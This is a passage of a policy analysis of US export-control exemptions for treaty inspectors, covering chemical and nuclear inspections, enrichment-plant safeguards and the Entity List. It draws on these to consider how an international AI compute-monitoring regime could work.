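A plant would have no time to get an export licence before an inspection. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, the US government should notify the plant of a routine inspection within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison. Without the exemption, a plant manager could have broken export control law by answering an inspector's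 questions and the 1998 Act by refusing.

*Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), a rule issued by BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, added the OPCW to License Exception GOV. It took effect on the day of publication. The bureau skipped the usual advance notice on the ground that the rule involved military and foreign affairs, and invited comments afterwards.

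### What paragraph (d) allows

Paragraph (d) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, as in force in June 2026, authorises the release of controlled technology "relating to a CWC inspection site". This includes what foreign members of the inspection team see at the plant and what people tell them, in the United States or abroad. These are only examples, so a process diagram that the plant manager hands over should also qualify.

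The paragraph also covers inspectors who use knowledge or experience from the United States in other countries, which might otherwise count as an export. An American chemist on an OPCW team in China can therefore draw on her years at an American plant when she asks questions there.

The technology must relate to the inspection site, so the paragraph would not cover a team's request for information about the company's research elsewhere. This limit may be hard to apply if the company uses the same reactor design in ten plants.

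The OPCW may receive controlled technology for training its inspectors, and American equipment and software for its headquarters, along with the technology to operate, maintain and repair them. The paragraph doesn't mention technology for developing or producing the equipment, so the OPCW can learn how to repair an American chemical detector but not how to build one. The OPCW must keep "effective control" of whatever it receives, which should prevent a government from borrowing the equipment to study how it is made.

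These permissions depend on strict protection of confidential business information under the EAR and other US laws. The paragraph doesn't specify who must provide that protection. A plant manager has little control over what an inspector does a year after the visit, so the condition probably refers to the legal safeguards around inspections and doesn't make the manager responsible for the inspector's later conduct.

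Inspectors cannot use the exception to take samples collected in the United States out of the country. A foreign laboratory that analysed a sample might learn about a company's catalyst or the impurities in its product, which can reveal how the company makes it. The 1998 Act separately forbids sending samples to any laboratory outside the country, so BIS could not permit this by changing the exception.

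The exception no longer covers equipment once the OPCW stops using it, and the OPCW has to follow the ordinary export rules when disposing of it. This prevents the exception from being used to supply controlled devices to others. The paragraph also excludes "600 series" items, which are military goods and technology on the EAR's control list, except for a group of close US partners.

Another restriction depends on nationality. Exporters may use License Exception GOV to send circuit boards that add processors to a computer. If the boards take the computer above a set performance level, nationals of countries that the United States classes as supporters of terrorism need BIS's permission to use it, even remotely. The restriction stops them from using an inspectorate's computer for other purposes, such as weapons calculations. An Iranian who works for the OPCW would need permission, but a Chinese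 colleague would not.

The 1999 version set a simpler limit, excluding computers capable of more than 10,000 million theoretical operations a second unless they were going to a group of favoured countries. A single H100 chip far exceeds that speed. An exemption for AI inspectors would also become outdated if it set a fixed limit on computing power that nobody updated.

Paragraph (d) applies only to items subject to the EAR. Under the inspection rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, plant staff may not reveal technical data covered by the ITAR to the inspectors without separate government authorisation. The company must identify such data and warn the US officials who accompany the team. This is a large gap, because the ITAR cover most of the chemicals most closely linked to weapons, including related technical data, so the exemption is most useful for commercial know-how.

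### Nuclear inspectors can receive equipment but not know-how

Paragraph (a) of the exception covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom, which does similar work in Europe. Exporters may send goods and software to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, its offices in Toronto and Tokyo, or Euratom's safeguards directorate in Luxembourg. The exporter must be a direct contractor of either body, or a US national laboratory acting on instructions from the State or Energy department.

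The IAEA may take the equipment from those offices to any country for inspection work. It could therefore take an American surveillance camera to a nuclear site in Iran, if no other US law prevented it. The IAEA must keep control of the camera or otherwise safeguard it, and return it to one of the listed offices when it is obsolete or no longer needed. These conditions prevent the inspected country from keeping the equipment.

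The EAR restrict exports for certain nuclear activities, even at sites that the IAEA inspects. Paragraph (a) exempts the monitoring itself from that restriction, so a camera that watches a reactor does not count as help in running it. The supercomputer rule, which might restrict repairs to a monitoring device in a Chinese AI cluster, does not seem to have a similar exemption.

The paragraph does not authorise exports of technology. BIS did not explain why in the text, but the reason may be that separate Energy Department rules cover much nuclear know-how. Letting inspectors check an enrichment plant without learning how its centrifuges work is a separate problem.

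Paragraph (a) also has more exclusions for equipment than paragraph (d):

| Item | IAEA and Euratom, paragraph (a) | OPCW, paragraph (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and software | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled technology | No | Yes, for inspection sites, training and the upkeep of equipment |
| Items on the EAR's Sensitive List | Only to close US partners | No specific exclusion |
| Items on the Very Sensitive List | No | No specific exclusion |
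| Controlled encryption items | No, though another exception may apply | No specific exclusion |
| Military "600 series" items | Only to close US partners | Only to close US partners |
| Samples | Not mentioned | Not if collected in the United States |
| Business confidentiality | No condition | Required |

The encryption exclusion would matter most if an AI agreement copied paragraph (a), because the code for checking chip signatures could then need a different exception or a licence.

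### The test-ban organisation is not covered

Neither paragraph mentions the CTBTO. The exception's title refers to "international organizations" in general, but its provisions are much narrower. Equipment that an exporter sends to the IAEA under paragraph (a) must be for IAEA safeguards, so the agency could not pass it on to the CTBTO for seismic stations.

Paragraph (c) covers cooperating governments and some organisations made up entirely of them. BIS's *Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations for the Use of License Exceptions* (2017) explains that the European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not, because their members include governments outside that group. The CTBTO's signatories include China, Russia and Iran, so it presumably does not qualify either. Paragraph (b) might cover a particular shipment within a US government programme,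 but it does not give the CTBTO standing permission.

The gap has mattered little so far because the CTBTO's recordings probably don't need an exemption, but it could delay a real inspection that used controlled American sensors. The exception doesn't name a pooled AI monitoring system either.

### How US law and the treaty guard against leaks

The 1998 Act requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. The President can object to an individual inspector, for example because of a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. Inspectors may look at anything on the premises that is relevant to compliance, but not at research, patent or pricing data unless the Convention requires it. The owner can refuse consent for any reason, and the government then has to get a warrant.

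OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, adds its own rules. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and they may not record unrelated information they happen to come across. They may not pass on what they learn about a member to "any State, organization or person outside the Technical Secretariat" (the OPCW's staff), including their own governments. Their duty to keep confidential information secret has no end date, and they also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

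Before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about a member, it must give that member at least 30 days' notice. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment serves this purpose and gives the United States a chance to object. Inspection reports may contain only facts that bear on compliance. The OPCW can keep photographs and plans locked up at the plant, so that inspectors use them only there.

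The Annex relies heavily on trust, because the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak confidential information. Its director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. Congress added stronger remedies by letting a company sue the US government if it believes an inspector has revealed its trade secrets. If the company presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it.

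The United States can then try to recover the money from those responsible. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's conduct, the Act requires sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, including a ban on exports of goods and technology on the US control list. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak would face sanctions for at least five years, though the President could waive them for national security reasons. The US government does not appear to have imposed any of these sanctions.

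### Sites that inspectors may not enter

These protections apply only when inspectors are admitted, and the United States has kept the power to exclude them from some places. A provision of the 1998 Act, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets the President refuse a chemical inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security.

The Convention gives members no such right. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, and the accused state must accept the inspectors, although it can shield unrelated secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Convention's American supporters argued that blocking such an inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty. They also feared that other countries would copy the President's power and the ban on exporting samples. The objection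 is strong, since a state with something to hide could cite national security just as easily. The power has not had a real test, because no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection.

The agreements between the United States and the IAEA set a corresponding limit on nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, to accept IAEA inspections, but it volunteered for them in an agreement that has been in force since 1980. That agreement opens US nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance.

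An additional protocol, in force for the United States since 2009, gives the IAEA wider access but keeps the exclusion. The United States decides when the exclusion applies. It can also admit inspectors on restricted terms, for instance after covering equipment. The 2006 law that implements the protocol bars nationals of countries designated as sponsors of terrorism from taking part in inspections on US territory.

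The IAEA accepted the nuclear exclusion in advance, so the United States can use it without breaking the agreement, but a President who blocked a chemical inspection would probably be breaking the Convention. Both powers make export controls less necessary, because inspectors cannot see controlled technology at a site they never enter. This may help explain why Commerce was willing to let chemical inspectors receive controlled technology. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would protect military data centres, but a state could also hide a forbidden training run at an excluded site.

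### The dispute over Article XI

The exemption covers inspectors' work, but members of the Convention disagree about whether they may keep export controls against one another at all. Article XI requires members to implement the Convention without hampering each other's economic or technological development. They may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and that impede peaceful trade or knowledge in chemistry. They must also review their existing trade rules.

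Iran, Cuba and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, have argued that the Australia Group's controls breach Article XI. The Convention already checks that its members' chemical activities are peaceful, through declarations and inspections. On this view, a smaller group of states has no right to treat those members as suspects and demand export licences as well. Article XI also refers to restrictions "in any international agreements", which the critics can read as including the Australia Group.

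The group's members reply that the article forbids only restrictions incompatible with the Convention. The Convention also obliges them never to help anyone make chemical weapons, and reviewing exports is one way to meet that duty. The Convention's lists also omit some chemicals useful for weapons, which supports the members' case. The Bureau of Export Administration noted in 1999 that the group controlled 54 ingredients, only some of which were on those lists. The group also controls production equipment.

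In August 1992, shortly before the negotiations ended, Australia stated on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with the Convention. Critics treat this as a promise that the group has not kept. The group's members can answer that they never agreed to accept membership of the Convention as proof of full compliance.

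The 1999 US rule partly supports both positions. It let other members of the Convention receive technology for making phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and two other chemicals without a chemical-weapons licence, which most non-members still needed. Joining the Convention therefore brought a benefit. But the rule also set a policy of generally refusing this technology to Iran on anti-terrorism grounds, although Iran had joined in 1997. When the US Senate approved ratification, it required the President to certify that the Convention did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls.

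The members have not settled the dispute. In 2011 they agreed on a framework for implementing Article XI that focused on cooperation, such as training and laboratory support. It did not require the Australia Group to end its controls, and no international court appears to have ruled on them. In practice the group's position has prevailed. It has grown from 30 members in 1999 to 43 now, including India, which joined in 2018 after years of criticising such controls.

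The text partly supports the critics' reading, but the word "incompatible" left each government to judge its own controls. An AI agreement that promised not to hamper its members' technological development, without naming the controls to be lifted, would probably leave the chip restrictions on China in place and give Beijing a permanent grievance.

### Inspectors are covered, but their governments are not

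The United States ratified the Convention in 1997, Congress passed the Act in 1998, and Commerce wrote the exemption in 1999, a year before the first inspections of American industry. By 1999, officials knew who the inspectors would work for, what they needed to see and what secrecy rules would bind them. The exemption relies on all three and has no general clause for inspectors under future treaties.

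Paragraph (d) authorises exports to the OPCW, and by the OPCW for official inspection and verification. A Chinese chemist inspecting a plant in Louisiana for the OPCW may use what she learns to judge whether the plant complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exception would not cover her later describing a controlled process to a ministry in Beijing, which would also break the treaty's confidentiality rules. It also would not cover a Chinese official who visited the same plant for his government, even if he asked the same questions.

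Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW routinely gives every member the other members' declarations and general reports on its verification results. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed in its regulations that the US government will provide confidential business information to the OPCW or to other members where the Convention requires it. Declarations mostly list chemicals, quantities and sites, much like the chip counts in an AI register, so they should rarely contain controlled technology.

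The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead give the American and Chinese governments everything the monitoring body received. An exemption modelled on paragraph (d) would let a Chinese inspector examine controlled technology at an American data centre, but would not let the monitoring body forward her detailed notes to the Chinese government.

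## Inspecting uranium enrichment plants without revealing how the centrifuges work

IAEA inspectors can check that a uranium enrichment plant is not making bomb material without learning how its centrifuges work. They measure the uranium that enters and leaves, and make a few unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, following agreed routes. An AI monitoring system could protect chip designs and training methods in much the same way, although inspectors can't weigh computation as they do uranium.

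### Why the design is secret

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium gas very fast, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Plants connect many centrifuges into cascades, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

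The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calculates that a plant has done 63% of the work of enriching uranium to 90% by the time it reaches 3.5%. Few states had centrifuge technology until a smuggling network that began in Pakistan spread it. Owners of the technology also guard their designs for commercial reasons.

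The IAEA has to inspect uranium enrichment plants with staff from many countries, including some that have no centrifuges. An inspector who studied a modern centrifuge closely could take home knowledge that export controls are meant to contain. The US exemption for the IAEA covers its equipment but not centrifuge know-how, so inspectors need a way to inspect the plants without learning how the centrifuges work.

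### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

IAEA inspectors were refused entry when they first asked to visit the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, a former IAEA negotiator recalls in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the US national laboratory PNNL. He says that from outside they could give no assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on released government papers, finds that disputes over inspectors' access had delayed a standard approach to inspections for more than a decade.

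In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up a joint project to settle how enrichment plants should be inspected. The IAEA and Euratom also took part. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had a joint enrichment programme but could not agree on a common position. According to Walker, by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own inspection agreement for the plant at Almelo.

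The Americans tried to work out how much access inspectors needed. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and narrowed them to ten candidates. They concluded that entering the centrifuge buildings could help inspectors find undeclared uranium, hidden withdrawal points, altered cascades and highly enriched uranium.

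One option would have kept the inspectors outside while plant staff carried a sealed radiation detector through the hall. The inspectors would have needed to verify reliably where the detector had been and whether the staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues judged this the most technically difficult option and possibly unworkable. Some designs for AI monitoring, in which a trusted machine reads the sensitive data and reports only a conclusion, would have to solve a similar problem.

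After two and a half years, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", a small number of surprise visits to the centrifuge halls. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984), a summary based on the project's own text, calls this the best solution for commercial plants in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The owners gave up their blanket refusal to admit inspectors, and the inspectors accepted limits on where they could go and what they could see.

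### Measuring what goes in and out

Most of the checking takes place outside the centrifuge halls. Before a plant opens, its operator describes the layout and equipment to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the description with the building. Photographs and drawings that the host country considers sensitive typically stay at the plant, in an enclosure that both the country and the IAEA have sealed (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*).

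Uranium arrives in steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. It leaves in other cylinders, either as enriched product or as "tails", the depleted remainder. Uranium does not disappear on the way through, so the amounts have to match. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in at 0.711% uranium-235, and the plant makes product at 5% and tails at 0.34%. The plant should produce about 79.6 kg of product and 920.4 kg of tails:

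- Uranium-235 going in: 1,000 × 0.711% = 7.11 kg
- Uranium-235 coming out: 79.6 × 5% + 920.4 × 0.34% ≈ 3.98 + 3.13 = 7.11 kg

If the operator secretly kept 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the remaining cylinders would be short by 0.9 kg of uranium-235, about an eighth of the total. An inspector can find that shortage without knowing anything about the centrifuges.

Inspectors check a random selection of cylinders. The operator has traditionally had to keep cylinders on site until inspectors could examine them. Inspectors aim to have all of the flow available for checking and to verify at least 20% of it, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019).

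IAEA inspectors usually weigh the uranium cylinders on the operator's scales, which are the most accurate available, and test the scales with standard weights that the IAEA keeps under seal. They measure enrichment by holding a radiation detector against the cylinder, with an uncertainty of 5–25%. For some cylinders they also send a sample to a laboratory, which cuts the uncertainty to 0.1–0.5% but can take months.

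Durst and colleagues describe either monthly scheduled inspections or three to six random, short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors also check the whole inventory once a year, which can take ten of them five working days at a large plant.

### Surprise visits to the centrifuge halls

The balance cannot show whether someone has altered the cascades, so inspectors also need to look at them. The clearest figures for these visits come from Boyer's slides, which are not an official IAEA or project text. At plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, inspectors make 4 to 12 random visits a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours of the request. Separative work measures enrichment effort, and enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5 tonnes of separative work.

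Two hours' notice presumably gives staff enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to dismantle a set of pipes. Inside, inspectors look for undeclared pipes, valves and places where someone could add or remove uranium. They can also measure the enrichment of the gas through a pipe wall. Since 1996 the IAEA has also taken samples from surfaces, because traces of highly enriched uranium can show that a plant has gone beyond its declared limit.

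Operators can set inspection routes that let inspectors see the piping but not the proprietary parts of the centrifuges. The IAEA tells designers to use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors away from a location would not adequately protect the secret. It also wants the pipes to be easy to trace by eye, since an inspector can't confirm that a hidden pipe goes where the drawing shows. Operators or national authorities generally do not allow surveillance cameras in the centrifuge halls.

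### What the method can miss

The project's approach directly addressed the production of highly enriched uranium and the theft of declared uranium. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) points out that it did not address "undeclared feed". An operator could bring in a cylinder of uranium that inspectors had never seen, enrich the uranium to the normal level, and remove the product and tails before the next inspection. The records for the declared cylinders would still balance. The extra product would not be bomb material, but a small secret plant could enrich it further.

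Measurement error is another weakness, and it grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA expects an operator's accounts to have a standard error of about 0.2%. Its benchmark for low-enriched uranium is a "significant quantity" of 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly one bomb's worth after further enrichment. Boyer and colleagues calculated the error in a year's accounts for plants of different sizes:

| Capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | Standard error (kg of uranium-235) | Standard error (significant quantities) |
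|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.35 |
| 3,000 | 79 | 1.1 |
| 6,000 | 158 | 2.1 |
| 9,000 | 236 | 3.2 |

The IAEA sets its alarm threshold at three times the standard error to limit false accusations. An operator who diverted exactly that amount would have a 50% chance of escaping detection, according to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009). At the largest plant in the table, that amount would be about 700 kg, or more than nine significant quantities.

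A large plant could also make enough enriched uranium for a bomb between inspections. A plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year does 5 tonnes, roughly what a bomb requires, in about 15 hours. Making the uranium would take longer in practice, because the plant would have to rearrange its pipes or pass the gas through the cascades several times. But even 12 visits a year would leave an average gap of a month, so inspectors also need instruments that monitor the plant continuously.

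### Checks between visits

One improvement makes the operator declare the plant's status before knowing when inspectors will come. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes a secure electronic "mailbox" for daily declarations, which the operator cannot take back. Inspectors who arrive at random times can compare the latest entry with the cylinders connected to the plant. A trial at Gronau in Germany showed that the approach was feasible.

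The operator of the Georges Besse II plant in France already weighed each cylinder continuously as it filled or emptied, and since November 2020 the IAEA has used those readings in its routine inspections. Software calculates whether the flows balance, and an undeclared cylinder connected to the plant would cause an imbalance. This considerably reduces the gap in the 1983 method.

The operator releases the sensor readings only every ten minutes and does not let inspectors connect directly to the sensors (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021, *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*). The parties chose this interval to keep the readings from revealing commercial information or the centrifuge technology. A one-way link stops anything on the inspectors' computers from travelling back and damaging the plant.

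Inspectors check this data against the plant's separate accounting scales, take samples and still make unannounced visits. The IAEA now needs 60% fewer inspection days at the plant, although Euratom has kept its effort the same. Vial and colleagues, who include staff from the IAEA, Euratom and the French authorities, were assessing their own project after only a few months of routine use. The arrangement had taken twelve years to develop.

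### How far the parallel with AI goes

In AI monitoring, inspectors would measure chip counts, power use and total computation, which correspond to the uranium cylinders, and stay away from chip designs and training methods, which correspond to the centrifuge. The match is loose, because chips do the work in a data centre as centrifuges do in an enrichment plant, so a chip count is also like the plant's declared capacity. At some plants the IAEA compares that capacity with the enrichment work needed for the declared output. Compute accounting would do something similar with chip-hours.

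This division fits US export law well, because the controls cover chip design files but probably not chip counts or power totals. Agreed routes and covered equipment could also help with site visits. A Chinese inspector could walk past covered racks in a Virginia data centre, count them and read the power meter without causing an export. Sealing documents on site would help less, because showing her a controlled file would still be an export.

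The approach at Georges Besse II could also help with detailed operating data, which is riskier to share when readings are more frequent. One power reading every ten minutes for a whole cluster would produce 12,960 readings in 90 days, far fewer than second-by-second records of every chip. The parties could negotiate the interval for AI data as they did for uranium, but they would have to test whether the slower readings could still expose a forbidden run.

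Small errors would matter even more than they do for uranium. If a cluster declared 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a quarter and the measurement had the IAEA's 0.2% standard error, the alarm threshold would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is above the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> for a single training run. Estimates of computation based on power readings would probably have a much larger error than 0.2%.

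The parallel is weakest where inspectors need an independent measurement. At an enrichment plant, they can weigh a cylinder, test the scale with their own weights and send a sample to their own laboratory. In AI monitoring, the figure for total computation usually comes from the operator's own systems, and a finished calculation leaves no physical product to measure. An inspector could test the counter by running a program of known size, much as she would test a scale. But an operator who controlled the software could make the counter accurate during the test and have it leave out other work afterwards.

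Inspectors could compare the operator's total with readings from power meters and network taps that they had installed or checked themselves. A meter on the building's electricity supply could confirm the total only roughly. Instruments closer to the chips would be more precise but could reveal how the company trains its models.

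## Huawei, the Entity List and the exemption for technical standards

In May 2019 BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. American firms became less active in international standards bodies because Huawei's engineers took part in the same meetings. BIS took five years and three rules to fix most of this problem. An AI monitoring system would face a similar one, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), part of China's AI safety network, has been on the list since March 2025. The exemption that BIS wrote for standards would probably let Americans design monitoring methods with BAAI, but it would not reliably let them send BAAI monitoring data.

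### What a listing does

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It has since widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS must have "reasonable cause to believe" that a foreign organisation has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides which organisations to list.

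Each Entity List entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. Huawei's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, which can normally go to China without a licence. An American company that writes a maintenance guide for an ordinary cooling pump can email the guide to most Chinese universities but needs a licence to email it to Huawei.

Huawei can't receive items under a licence exception unless its Entity List entry allows it, according to BIS's rule on entities acting, or at significant risk of acting, against US interests. An exemption for AI inspectors modelled on License Exception GOV would therefore not cover a listed organisation unless BIS also changed its entry or the rules for the list.

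The Entity List licence requirement does not cover information outside the EAR, so an American operator could probably send chip counts and power totals to Huawei as freely as to anyone else in China. Huawei's listing matters more for the training configuration, which may be EAR99 technology.

A listing restricts what an organisation receives, not what it sends. American analysts could read a declaration from a Huawei data centre without a US licence, but might need one to explain to Huawei how to repair the meter that produced its figures. For some listed organisations, including Huawei, the licence requirement also covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. A European power meter could need a US licence if the factory that made its chips used American equipment.

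BIS can also list an address, and the licence requirement then covers every organisation that uses it (BIS). A monitoring office that rented rooms in such a building would need a licence to receive American software, even if nobody had accused the office of anything.

A dispute about monitoring could itself lead to a listing. BIS checks abroad whether exported goods are being used as promised, and it may list an organisation that obstructs a check. It may also list an organisation because the host government persistently blocks the check, even though the organisation can't control this. If Beijing refused a check on American AI chips in a Chinese data centre, BIS could list the operator, which would restrict what the monitoring system could send it.

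### Military and intelligence recipients

Separate rules cover military end users and military-intelligence end users, and an exporter may have to apply them to organisations that BIS has never named. For China, the rule on military end users covers only listed items, and BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. But BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines these users broadly, to include the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence organisations and anyone whose work is intended to support military end uses. China's Ministry of Public Security, which shares responsibility for AI regulation, seems to qualify.

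The military-intelligence rule covers any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, if the exporter knows that the item is going to a military-intelligence user (BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*). Commerce extended this rule worldwide in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

Americans may also need a licence to help certain military-intelligence users, even when no item subject to the EAR changes hands. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) explains that a rule on assistance for weapons proliferation already worked this way, and that BIS extended it to these users in January 2021. For example, an American who interpreted power readings for a Chinese military-intelligence unit might need a licence for the help, even though the readings themselves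 needed none.

The table shows when an American sender would normally need a licence for a recipient in China. The Entity List column is for a recipient whose entry is as broad as Huawei's.

| Information | Ministry with no military role | Military end user | Organisation on the Entity List | Military-intelligence user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power totals | No | No | No | Possibly, for the sender's help |
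| Unlisted (EAR99) technology | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technology listed only for anti-terrorism reasons | No | Yes, if the rule names the item | Yes | Yes |
| Design technology for advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules are stricter for Russia. Any item subject to the EAR needs a licence to go to a Russian military end user, and BIS's policy is to refuse nearly all applications. If Russia joined a pooled system with equal access for all members, American operators would have to be at least as careful with EAR99 technology as they are with Huawei.

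### Why American firms held back

Technical standards are shared specifications that let one company's phone work on another company's network. Engineers from competing companies write them together in meetings and email groups, and much of what they share is unpublished. An American engineer who explained an unpublished idea while a Huawei engineer listened could be exporting technology to Huawei. *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, the Linux Foundation's guide for open-source developers, describes uncertainty about whether the mere presence of an organisation on the Entity List could turn a technical conversation into a violation.

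Within a week of the listing, BIS addressed part of the problem by issuing a temporary licence that let American companies do what was necessary to develop 5G mobile standards with Huawei in recognised standards bodies. It extended the licence until August 2020.

American companies "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies" anyway, as BIS acknowledged in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the 2024 rule that created the present exemption. One reason was that other listed organisations, not just Huawei, were present. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a less than ideal place to meet. One organisation told BIS that it expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that listed parties might attend.

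In May 2019 the IEEE, the US-based engineering society behind the Wi-Fi standards, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after consulting the US Commerce Department. In the same period, the RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for designing processors, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland after members worried about political disruption.

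The evidence that companies withdrew is stronger than the evidence of how many did. BIS gave no count of absent companies or missing proposals. It described the damage while justifying a looser rule, and the companies and standards groups that commented stood to gain from such a rule. Still, an agency has little reason to invent harm from its own controls, and the lawyers' caution is believable because even an honest mistake could bring civil penalties.

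### How BIS rewrote the exemption

In June 2020 BIS let companies release some low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates in a "standards organization", using a US government definition. Companies said the definition was too narrow and still discouraged them from taking part.

The September 2022 version dropped the definition and covered "standards-related activity". It applied to all organisations listed under the main Entity List provision, as long as the participants intended to publish the standard. But BIS had listed more than 400 organisations under other provisions since the 2020 rule, and the exemption did not apply to them or to the separate military rules. A company still had to find out who else was in the meeting and keep checking that none of them had been added to a restricted list.

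In July 2024 BIS took a different approach. It removed the information from the EAR, so the licence rules for particular recipients no longer applied to it. The information must meet two conditions:

- It is EAR99, or on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only, or one of certain kinds of encryption software and technology.
- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

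BIS concluded that losing influence over standards was a much greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology to listed organisations. Other countries would write the standards without American companies, which would then have to redesign their products to comply. Commenters also warned that a large listed company might find a security flaw and keep it secret if the others excluded it. BIS cited the example of the UN's civil aviation body, where American and Russian officials both work on safety standards.

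The 2024 rule also dropped a requirement that compliance with the standard be voluntary. That requirement would have caused trouble for a protocol that a treaty made compulsory. The exemption now also expressly covers work on standards after publication, and it was still in BIS's online text in August 2026. There appears to be no public measure of whether the exemption led companies to return to the meetings.

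### Which Chinese organisations might take part

China has not chosen an organisation to receive data from a pooled AI monitoring system. The industry ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, both oversee AI and would be natural candidates. China could also pick a military body, as the United States did for the nuclear test ban, where an Air Force unit runs its national data centre.

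For technical work, the government might turn to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Chinese institutions launched in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include BAAI, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

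In March 2025, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, to the Entity List. It was among a group of organisations that BIS linked to advanced AI and computing for the Chinese military. BAAI objected to the listing. A year earlier, it had hosted a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, so it is one of the Chinese institutions with the most experience of the kind of discussion a monitoring agreement would need.

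The other three members named above do not appear to be on the list, but several likely sources of expertise are, including some of China's national supercomputing centres and the AI developer Zhipu. Huawei would be hard to leave out altogether, because it makes many of the AI chips in Chinese data centres and its engineers would know how to connect monitoring devices to them. An American operator would need to recheck every name before each exchange of technology, since BIS can amend the list at any time.

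The association is legally separate from its members, so BAAI's listing does not automatically put the association on the Entity List. But a listed organisation can be a party to a transaction as the end user, even if someone else receives the data. If an American company sent the association a training configuration that is not on the Commerce Control List, knowing that BAAI's staff would analyse it, the company would probably need a licence. The same would apply if the data went to a ministry known to rely on BAAI.

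China could avoid some of this by naming an unlisted institute as the recipient and keeping the technical files there. Beijing might reject this arrangement because the US list would then influence which Chinese experts could read the data.

### Companies owned by listed organisations

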